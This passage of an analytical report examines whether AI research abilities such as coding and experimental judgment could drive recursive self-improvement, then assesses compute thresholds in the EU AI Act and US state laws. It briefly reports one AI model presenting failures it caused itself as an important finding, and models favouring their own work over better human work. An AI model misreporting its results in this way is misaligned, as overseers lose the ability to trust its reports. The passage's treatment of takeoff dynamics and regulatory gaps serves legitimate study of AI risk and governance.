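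Chalmers calls the extent of these correlations a "substantive open question" and considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious threat to self-amplification. The obstacle he thinks is most likely to prevent an explosion does not depend on how intelligence is measured. People or AI systems may choose not to create more capable successors, or may prevent others from doing so.

He also assumes, in using programming as an example of G, that a better programmer can build a proportionately better programmer. Building a better AI model takes code, well-chosen experiments and enough computing power to run them. If the experiments and computing power don't improve too, a large gain in programming ability might produce only a small gain in G′.

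## Self-improvement when AI research needs several abilities

Suppose an AI research project takes ten days, five for writing code and five for choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If an AI system makes the coding a hundred times faster, the project still takes 5.05 days. The team works almost twice as fast, and even instant coding wouldn't get the project below five days.

Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion argument needs only one capacity that amplifies itself. But the capacity to build better AI may consist of several abilities that improve at very different speeds. If so, whether that capacity amplifies itself depends on how those abilities combine and on whether a gain in one leads to gains in the others.

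### What a large gain in coding is worth

Economists use production functions to calculate output from inputs. One family of these functions has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). It ranges from inputs that can fully replace each other to inputs that can't replace each other at all. Take two equally important abilities, coding (C) and judgment (J), which here means choosing experiments and interpreting results. The function is

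research output = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × J^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ is at most 1. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily a team can use more of one ability in place of the other. In the table, both abilities start at 1, so output does too. Coding then improves a hundredfold.

| How the abilities combine | ρ | Coding 100, judgment 1 | Coding 100, judgment 2 | Coding unlimited, judgment 1 |
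|---|---|---|---|---|
| They substitute freely (average) | 1 | 50.5 | 51 | No limit |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 10 | 14.1 | No limit |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 1.98 | 3.92 | 2 |
| The weaker one binds (minimum) | −∞ | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The harmonic mean applies to the ten-day project because a fast coder still has to wait for someone to choose the next experiment. Doubling coding from 100 to 200 would raise output only from 1.98 to 1.99, while doubling judgment instead would raise it to 3.92. The limit also depends on how much of the work needs judgment. If judgment took one day out of ten instead of five, instant coding would make the project ten times as fast.

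The right value of ρ depends on the research. A team whose experiments are small and quick can try every variant of an idea, so coding can substitute for judgment. If each experiment occupies thousands of chips for a month, the team needs judgment to choose which ones to run.

Early experience with AI assistance is a poor guide to ρ. When coding has improved by only 10%, output is 1.050 with the average and 1.048 with the harmonic mean, and no lab could measure that difference. The difference becomes large only after one ability has improved much more than the other.

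The value of ρ can also determine which of two AI systems is the better researcher. Suppose one system scores 100 for coding and 1 for judgment, and another scores 4 for both. The first produces far more if the abilities substitute freely (50.5 to 4), but about half as much under the harmonic mean (1.98 to 4). A production function reduces abilities to one number, as a composite index does, but facts about how research works determine its weights, so choosing them doesn't require a definition of intelligence. The resulting ranking applies only to research. The inputs also need a ratio scale, so "a hundred times better at coding" has to mean something like a hundred times as much code of the same quality per hour.

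### One ability that runs away

The next question is how the abilities change over time. In the simplest case, coding improves itself and may also improve judgment:

dC/dt = 0.5 × C

dJ/dt = q × C

Here dC/dt and dJ/dt are the yearly rates of improvement in coding and judgment, and q is how strongly coding improves judgment. If both abilities start at 1, coding grows exponentially and reaches 100 after 9.2 years. At that point judgment is still 1 if q is zero, but it has reached 20.8 if q is 0.1, and it then stays at about a fifth of coding. An ability that speeds up its own improvement can therefore grow exponentially while the other stays the same, unless it also improves the other.

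AI systems could use their coding ability to improve their successors' judgment, for example by writing practice environments in which the successors choose experiments and a program grades the results. This would be harder for judgments that take years to prove right or wrong.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI systems find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. They take seriously the possibility that narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones barely improve.

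As Chalmers noted, two abilities can also grow explosively together when neither could do so alone. If coding improves only judgment and judgment improves only coding, and each grows at a rate of 0.3 times the other's level, both grow exponentially. If either effect is removed, the growth is no longer exponential.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar result for organizations. It calculates a reproduction number, like the one used for diseases, that compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder further progress has become. Improvements amplify if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Suppose a 1-point improvement in either of two labs leads to 0.6 points of further improvement in the same lab and 0.5 points in the other. Progress would fade in either lab alone, but together, a point in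 each lab leads to 1.1 points in each, so progress amplifies. Burtsev applies this only to organizations, but the same mathematics works for abilities. Showing that coding does not amplify itself therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

### Delays and ceilings

The equations above unrealistically let coding keep improving itself no matter how poor judgment is. In practice, research improves coding, and research needs both abilities. Suppose research output is the harmonic mean of coding and judgment, and coding improves each year by half of that output. The table shows what happens if the same research improves judgment at different speeds.

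| Judgment improves | Years until research output is 100 times higher |
|---|---|
| As fast as coding | 9 |
| Half as fast | 14 |
| A tenth as fast | 46 |
| Not at all | Never (output stays below 2) |

In the third row, judgment delays the explosion by 37 years but doesn't prevent it. The weaker ability limits how fast research output grows, but growth is still exponential in the long run. Judgment imposes a ceiling only in the last row. All these figures assume that improvements don't get harder to find. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays or create a ceiling, even if neither ability lagged behind the other.

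Some bottlenecks are resources rather than abilities. Cunningham and colleagues list human labor, data and three uses of computing power: training AI models, running experiments and running the AI systems that do the research. A brilliant AI researcher with no free chips has to wait, just as a fast coder has to wait for an experiment to run. Better judgment would help by getting more out of each chip, but only to the extent that good choices can replace experiments.

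### Where takeoff models use a single number

Cunningham and colleagues describe AI progress with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. It feeds back into its own growth in two ways. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find more algorithms. Progress accelerates without any extra people or chips if

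effect of past discoveries + (effect of AI on discoveries × effect of algorithms on AI) > 1

With made-up elasticities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so growth gradually slows. If AI became twice as useful for making discoveries, the total would be 1.2 and growth would speed up.

"AI" in this formula is a single variable, which Cunningham and colleagues measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, though the figure has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. It counts a point gained through better mathematics the same as a point gained through better choice of experiments, even if the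 second helps research far more. Bottlenecks can still enter the calculation, because they reduce the effect of AI on discoveries, but forecasters can't use the index to predict when that will happen.

Burtsev's capability variable is a weighted average, across research tasks, of how far each task's cost has fallen on a logarithmic scale. He says that it isn't a universal measure of intelligence, which avoids one objection, but averaging can still hide a bottleneck. Suppose a project consists of a coding task and a judgment task that have equal weight and each cost $1,000. If the coding cost falls to $10 and the judgment cost stays the same, the variable rises as much as if both costs had fallen to $100. The project costs $1,010 in the first case and $200 in the second. Burtsev accounts for such problems separately, with a factor for the share of the potential gain that remains after review,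 testing and other limits.

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework divides research into many tasks and combines them with a CES function, so tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest. It ranks the tasks in a single order by how much training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, an AI system needs to do them. The framework therefore assumes that a system that can do a hard task can also do all the easier ones, which doesn't fit the uneven abilities of today's AI models well. In later work at Forethought, a research organization, Davidson and Daniel Eth examine whether software improvements alone could sustain an intelligence explosion while the stock of chips stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues read Davidson and Eth's estimates as suggesting that past discoveries alone don't speed up later ones enough, so an explosion would also need better AI to speed up research.

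The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further in separating abilities. Its takeoff model has a milestone called the automated coder, which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. After that milestone, the speed of takeoff depends heavily on how fast "research taste" improves. Research taste is roughly skill at choosing what to study, designing experiments and interpreting them. Coding and taste can improve at different rates, but effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, drives both, so a lab in this model can't become much better at one without improving at the other.

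Epoch AI has drafted something closer to an ability profile for AI research. It lists over sixty tasks in six categories and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A forecast based on these ratings would also require knowing how the tasks combine. If every task were rated 4, research might be much faster, or people might still have to finish every task.

Using one number to represent several abilities is reasonable if they keep a stable relationship to one another. The strong general factor in benchmark scores suggests they often do, at least on average. But a forecast of self-improvement extends that relationship to AI systems far more capable than any in the data, and there is now evidence that the relationship can change quickly.

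### How well AI models choose experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models design experiments and learn from them, separately from how well they code. It uses eight new research tasks, in areas such as choosing training text and making AI models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a second model (always Claude Opus 4.8) writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The model being tested then chooses the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, or 120 hours have passed.

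Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coder and the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. An AI model's compute multiplier is the computing time the best expert on a task needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. A multiplier of 2 means the model reached the score in half the computing time.

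The multiplier is one of the few measures of an AI ability with a meaningful ratio scale. Within the limits of the tasks, doubling it has the same effect as running experiments twice as fast, so it can go directly into a production function.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 AI models, with a multiplier of 2.3, though the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

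But final scores relative to the expert's doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. Both trends can be right because scores often rise slowly late in a run, so a slightly better method may save many hours of computing without raising the final score by much. The compute multiplier is more relevant for a lab that is short of chips, while the final score matters more to one that wants the best possible result and can wait for it.

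The relationship between the multiplier and the ECI also changed. Before December 2025 the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points, and since then it has doubled with every 4.6. A ten-point rise on the index therefore corresponded to a 1.6-fold improvement in the earlier period and a 4.5-fold improvement in the later one. Predictions of this ability based on the index in late 2025 would have been far too low. Each trend fits the data closely within its period, so the index was useful until the relationship changed.

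A high multiplier can hide weaknesses. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first repeated an experiment to measure how much its result varied, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also seldom gave up on an idea partway through, and it bundled several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

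An AI classifier also sorted 540 of the AI models' final submissions by originality, and none had a major component that was new to the literature. The experts invented nothing either, which weakens this as evidence of a gap. They adjusted standard recipes in 20% of their submissions, combined known methods in 72% and modified a known method in 8%. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to develop a new idea.

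The tasks also came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never attempted these harder versions and might also have done worse.

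### Coding and judgment at work

Anthropic's figures also suggest that AI is more advanced at coding than at other parts of AI research. The company reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. That estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own AI models.

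Forty-five times as much code is not 45 times as much useful work. Even if it were, the team in the ten-day example would finish its projects only 1.96 times as fast. The 26% figure is a better measure of how close AI is to running the whole process, and it was under 1% in February. If the ratings are even roughly right, that is very fast progress on the part of the work that coding alone can't speed up.

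In Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, which is partly research, Hong and colleagues found in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the requirements for an employee's work. Here too, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

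An error like that can set a lab back more than a bug, because a program that crashes gets fixed, while a false finding may send the next several experiments in the wrong direction. If a person has to check every conclusion, checking becomes the slow part of the project. Hong and colleagues also warn that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean AI models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may be meeting the easier requirements first. For example, AI models can suggest promising research directions but have more trouble turning them into workable experiments.

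The November round is even clearer evidence against using a single index to forecast research. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to judge which of its successors is better.

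### Whether the weaker abilities are catching up

The same tests suggest that judgment is improving. If Epoch AI's two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points from one release to the next, while OpenAI's gained none. Hong and colleagues had already removed a simple task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. On TasteVal, AI models went from far below the expert standard to above it in about three years.

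Other parts of judgment are improving more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked AI models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't have to use computing time to get it. A naive guess is that the next score will equal the last one. The best AI models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

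TasteVal gives the researcher a problem to solve, so it can't measure the ability to choose a problem worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to measuring that ability. Baig et al. showed AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig et al. estimate that human researchers would score 77%. More reasoning helped, since the same model scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. But the test rewards agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed, so an AI model with better judgment than the experts could get a mediocre score.

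Forecasts depend heavily on how fast these less measured abilities improve. Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of progress in taste into the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, using parameters chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the model. The model's probability that improvements in taste alone would produce ever faster progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations. The calculation assumes that unmeasured skills, including the choice of problems, improve as fast per ECI point as the skills TasteVal measures. If the choice of problems improves much more slowly, the calculation doesn't support the earlier date.

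They also added experimental taste to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation and got a less clear-cut result. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, acceleration sustains itself over most of the plausible range for the value of better researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, acceleration sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A modest remaining need for human researchers could therefore make a large difference to whether acceleration sustains itself.

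The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts twice in 2026. In the first-quarter update, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, every contributor to its latest update expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Replacing the best researchers requires judgment as well as coding, so this forecast implies that the remaining weaknesses will delay progress by a year or so at most. The main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. That supports the view that current bottlenecks do not set a lasting limit on progress, but better coding could speed up a lab's research a lot long before the lab reached the limit that judgment imposes.

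Computing power for experiments may be harder to replace than any human skill. Jaffe and Sherburn found some sign that extra thinking can replace part of it. When they made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, its compute multiplier rose by 38% for 53% more money, although the uncertainty range includes no gain. Their tasks all fit on one chip, whereas at the largest scale a lab may be able to run only a few experiments, and some methods that work in small AI models fail in large ones. An AI researcher with excellent judgment would waste fewer of those experiments but would still have to wait for the results.

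## Training compute as a legal threshold

Training compute is the input to AI development that outsiders can most easily count, so several laws give a developer extra duties once a model's training compute passes a fixed number of FLOP. The developer can estimate that compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

A compute threshold always ranks models on a single scale, because any two amounts of compute can be compared. How much that matters depends on how the law treats models above the threshold.

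### The rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for AI models on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. Under Article 51, as of July 2026, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

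This presumption is hard to rebut. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, for example by showing benchmark results well below those of the most advanced models. But the developer bears the burden of proof, the duties apply while the Commission considers the case, and promised safeguards don't count in the developer's favor.

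The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The Act's criteria for doing so, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, begin with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the amount of compute, and the kinds of input and output. The first three overlap heavily, because compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data. The Commission also mentions capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools.

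A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps the Commission decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Commission says it can't give a precise list of the abilities that make a model general, so it uses compute, which it calls an "imperfect proxy", together with the kind of output the model produces. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised the same difficulty about listing and weighing abilities.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in 2025 (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). However, California and New York have since written the 10^26 figure into state law.

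| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test the model and reduce risks | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Safety disclosures and incident reports, with further duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Similar to California's law | Signed in December 2025 |
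| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

The EU rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), and the Commission can now fine developers that break them. The American state laws are less secure, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

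### From compute to a particular danger

A regulator who treats compute as a sign of danger infers that more compute leads to lower pretraining loss, that lower loss means more general ability, and that a model with more general ability is better at each dangerous task, such as planning a cyberattack or helping with a biological weapon.

The first inference has good support. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which loss falls predictably as developers add compute and data. For many large language models, the Commission's guidelines approximate training compute as

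training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or word fragment in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP. So does a model with a trillion parameters trained on 1.67 trillion tokens, but it would probably predict text less well, because it has too little data for its size. Developers have a strong incentive to avoid such a waste, which makes compute a better guide in practice than it would be if they chose the proportions at random.

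The second inference also has some support. Caputo says loss correlates reasonably well with practical ability across a range of economically valuable tasks, though models occasionally show abilities that nobody predicted. The third inference relies on the general factor in benchmark scores, which is strong, but few of the benchmarks behind it measure dangerous abilities.

Compute may be only fairly weakly correlated with a particular danger even if each of the three steps connecting them is strong. Suppose the correlation at each step is 0.9 and the errors at one step are unrelated to those at the next. The correlation between compute and the danger is then 0.9³, or about 0.73. If all the quantities follow bell curves, a threshold that covers the top 10% of models by compute will include only about half of the most dangerous 10%. Lowering the threshold to cover the top 30% will include about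 85% of them, but more than 70% of the models covered won't be among the most dangerous 10%. A regulator can accept that many false positives if models above the threshold only receive closer scrutiny.

### Better algorithms pull the threshold two ways

As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement halved every year, matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026, an eighth of the EU threshold.

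As training runs get bigger, more models exceed the legal threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more models added each year than the year before. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were about to pass the EU threshold, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission had not committed to doing so.

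Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on what it is meant to identify. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which according to the guidelines isn't a fixed level. On that definition, the threshold should rise as the leading models get larger. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2023 doesn't become safer because newer models can help more. To keep covering models with that ability, the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve.

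The two approaches soon produce very different thresholds. Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs quadruples each year, while the compute needed for a given ability halves. After three years, a threshold of 10^25 that follows the leading models has risen to 6.4 × 10^26, which is 512 times the 1.25 × 10^24 reached by one that follows the fixed ability. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the thresholds for changes such as algorithmic improvements so that they "reflect the state of the art", which favors following the leading models.

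One alternative is effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. Some developers use multiples of it to decide when to test a new model. But it is harder for outsiders to check, because they would need to know how much a company's unpublished methods had improved.

### What reinforcement learning does to the count

Caputo argued in 2025 that the laws rested on a "pretraining paradigm" that might be ending. Leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs, and they were turning to other methods, such as training models to reason at length. The forecast that pretraining would stall now looks wrong. In November 2026 METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But companies did shift to reinforcement learning, which is a problem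 for thresholds whether or not pretraining keeps improving.

Caputo worried that the Act's wording would have to be read quite broadly to cover the new methods. Under the Commission's later guidelines, which take this broad reading, developers should as a general rule count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including any that directly updates its parameters. California's law also counts reinforcement learning. A difficulty remains, because a FLOP used for reinforcement learning affects a model's capabilities differently from a FLOP used for pretraining.

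In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model receives per unit of compute in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. During most of pretraining, each token provides up to about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning on a long task, the model may produce more than a million tokens before it receives at most one bit, which tells it whether it succeeded. Reinforcement learning on such tasks therefore provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of compute.

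Yet reinforcement learning has clearly worked. Ord's best guess is that it teaches a narrow skill in depth without adding much breadth. An earlier system from Google DeepMind was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Pretraining exposes a model to nearly every subject people have written about, so progress in one area used to be a good sign of progress in others. Ord expects this link to weaken as reinforcement learning grows. He also cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that rewards for partial success could raise them.

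If he is right, models trained with the same total compute can be very different. A large amount of pretraining suggests broad knowledge, including of chemistry and computer security, while a large amount of reinforcement learning suggests practice at particular tasks, which the total doesn't identify. This practice may also raise some dangers faster than others, because a program can check at once whether an attack on a test server worked, but checking a biological procedure can take weeks in a laboratory.

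The loss of breadth seems small so far. One factor still dominated the benchmark scores that Zhu collected in July 2026, though scores on subjects that developers train for might not show a growing gap between practiced and unpracticed skills.

### Extra computation and smaller copies

A model can also become more capable after training if it reasons for longer, tries a problem many times, or works inside software that gives it tools and a memory. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one imposes duties on this extra computation. It suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that compensates with more computation during use.

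A model that finds a working solution 10% of the time has an 88% chance of finding at least one in 20 independent attempts. Repeated attempts only help someone who can recognize the right answer. An attacker can run malicious code to see whether it works, but someone with 20 recipes for a pathogen and no laboratory can't tell which one to trust. The extra computation for repeated attempts may therefore add more to cyber risk than to biological risk, even with the same model. It also costs money on every use, which limits what a lone attacker can get from it.

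Distillation is another way to stay under the threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student can come close to the teacher's performance, particularly on narrow tasks. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count toward the student's total.

Suppose a company trains a student model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens generated by a teacher model with 500 billion parameters. Training the student takes about 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The company must also count the compute used to generate the text, unless the text is publicly accessible. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is about a fifth of the EU threshold, even if the teacher's training took many times the threshold. If the text was publicly accessible, the student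 would fall below even the 10^23 mark for general-purpose models.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, expect small models derived from large ones to inherit at least some of their risks. They note that the guidelines treat a distilled version as part of the original model if the original developer makes it, but not if another company does. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to deal with this by covering models distilled from a covered model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

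The rule for companies that modify someone else's model has a similar weakness. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. A company could train such a model on virology using a thousandth of that compute. This might greatly increase one dangerous ability while barely changing the model's general ability, but the company would not take on a developer's duties because the rule considers only the amount of compute.

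### Narrow scientific models

Inferring danger from general ability is least reliable for a model that does only one thing. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to simulate weather or physical systems isn't a general-purpose model if it can only do a narrow set of tasks. By the same reasoning, a model that can do little except design proteins would fall outside the systemic-risk rules, however large it was and however useful to someone designing a toxin. The EU's category requires a model to be both general and highly capable, so it excludes a specialized model even if that model far exceeds the capability condition in its own field.

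Executive Order 14110 set its threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one, a rare attempt to vary the threshold with the danger. This kept the advantages of counting compute and dropped only the assumption that the same amount of compute is equally dangerous in every field.

Setting a threshold for each field requires choosing the fields in advance, and a new danger may not fit any of them. The word "mainly" also leaves a gap, since a model trained on 40% biological data and 60% ordinary text would have faced only the general threshold. Even within a field, compute is still a rough guide to risk. A model trained on virus DNA could pose a very different risk from one trained on wheat DNA with the same compute.

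### A filter or a verdict

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Ansari's summary, she considers compute thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk changes over time, more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and thresholds ignore what people do with a model after training.

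Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend a more limited use of the same number, as an initial filter that picks out models for further scrutiny. Compute correlates with ability, and it is easy to measure, available early, and verifiable by outsiders. They accept that thresholds would become less useful if scaling laws stopped holding.

Hooker's objections seriously weaken the case for a rule that treats every model above a compute threshold as dangerous and every model below it as safe, but they are less damaging to a threshold used only to select models for testing. If this filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on tests. The models it misses, such as distilled models, narrow scientific models and models that gain a lot from extra computation, are a more serious problem because nobody may examine them. Regulators therefore need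 another way to identify such models.

Even if ability has many partly independent dimensions, a compute threshold can still work as a filter that selects models for further examination. Compute only has to correlate reasonably well with the dangers that matter, and the examination can assess each danger separately. Using the threshold as a verdict on whether a model is dangerous requires much more. One number would have to represent the model's skills in biology, hacking and persuasion, although a model could be safe in two of these and dangerous in the third.

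The EU's presumption is partly a filter, because its main consequence is a duty to evaluate the model, and partly a verdict, because developers rarely get out of the category. The Commission's text is also ambiguous about models with uneven abilities. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. This test is easy to apply if another model is better in every area. But if the model is behind in mathematics, coding and general knowledge and ahead in virology, the answer depends on whether "capabilities" means the overall level or any one of them. A regulator worried about pathogens should prefer the second reading.

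Observers disagree about how much the presumption will matter in practice. Meyers and colleagues, whose project had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, among others, call compute a "one-dimensional technical metric" and complain that it draws effort away from the real question of what a model can do. They think the threshold helped get the rules started but expect it to matter less as the Commission gains experience, because there are few enough companies involved to examine each one individually. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only criterion that gives officials a definite cutoff.

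So far the Commission's plans fit Caputo's prediction better. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to postpone. Changing the threshold is much easier than settling the criteria, which requires agreement on how to judge several abilities.

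### Several criteria, or rules for companies

According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's preamble, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and can take the number of users into account. Meyers and colleagues like the idea of counting users, which is simple, hard to manipulate and independent of how developers build their models.

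The number of users is a good guide to harms that grow with exposure, such as bad medical advice, but a poor guide to the risk of a biological weapon, because a single user is enough to cause that harm. A threshold based on users would also take effect only after release, so it would lack the main advantage of a compute threshold.

A law can also combine several criteria. If it adds them up with weights, it produces another composite index, in which low scores on other risks can offset a very high score on one. For example, a model that scores 9 out of 10 for biological risk and 2 for each of four other risks averages 3.4, less than a model that scores 4 on everything. A rule that requires an examination whenever any one score passes 7 would catch the first model without needing any weights. However, it would also produce more false alarms, since each added test is another chance to flag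 a harmless model.

Laws can also regulate companies instead of individual models. A company rule can cover everything a developer does, including models it hasn't released, small copies of its large models and the computing power it sells to users, without requiring anyone to rank the models. But if the rule selects companies by revenue, it relies on a weak sign of danger, and a well-funded lab with nothing to sell may have very little revenue. California's law applies its heaviest duties only to developers that pass both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Those duties don't apply to a high-revenue company whose models all stay below 10^26 FLOP, or to a low-revenue company with a much larger model.

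The next table applies three simple rules to four imaginary models. The company rule here covers every model from a company with annual revenue above $500 million, regardless of the model's training compute.

| Model | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^23 FLOP on mainly biological data | Company revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model from a large company (10^26 FLOP) | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
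| Medium-sized model from a large company, with heavy computation at the time of use (5 × 10^24 FLOP) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Protein-design model from a start-up (10^24 FLOP) | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| General model that a start-up distilled from a competitor's (2 × 10^24 FLOP) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Together, the three rules cover three of the four models without requiring an overall ranking. None of them covers the distilled model. The European Commission could still designate it, and says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in such a case. But officials would first need a reason to look at it, such as a test result or a report of misuse.

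## Prediction loss and capability indices as limits on development

A developer that finds a better pretraining algorithm can build the same model with less computation, and so stay under a compute threshold. A limit on pretraining loss would still apply to that model, because it depends on how well the model predicts text, however little computation the developer used. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies base shared limits on pretraining loss. The proposal treats a single quantity as a measure of general intelligence more openly than any compute law does.

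### Calculating loss

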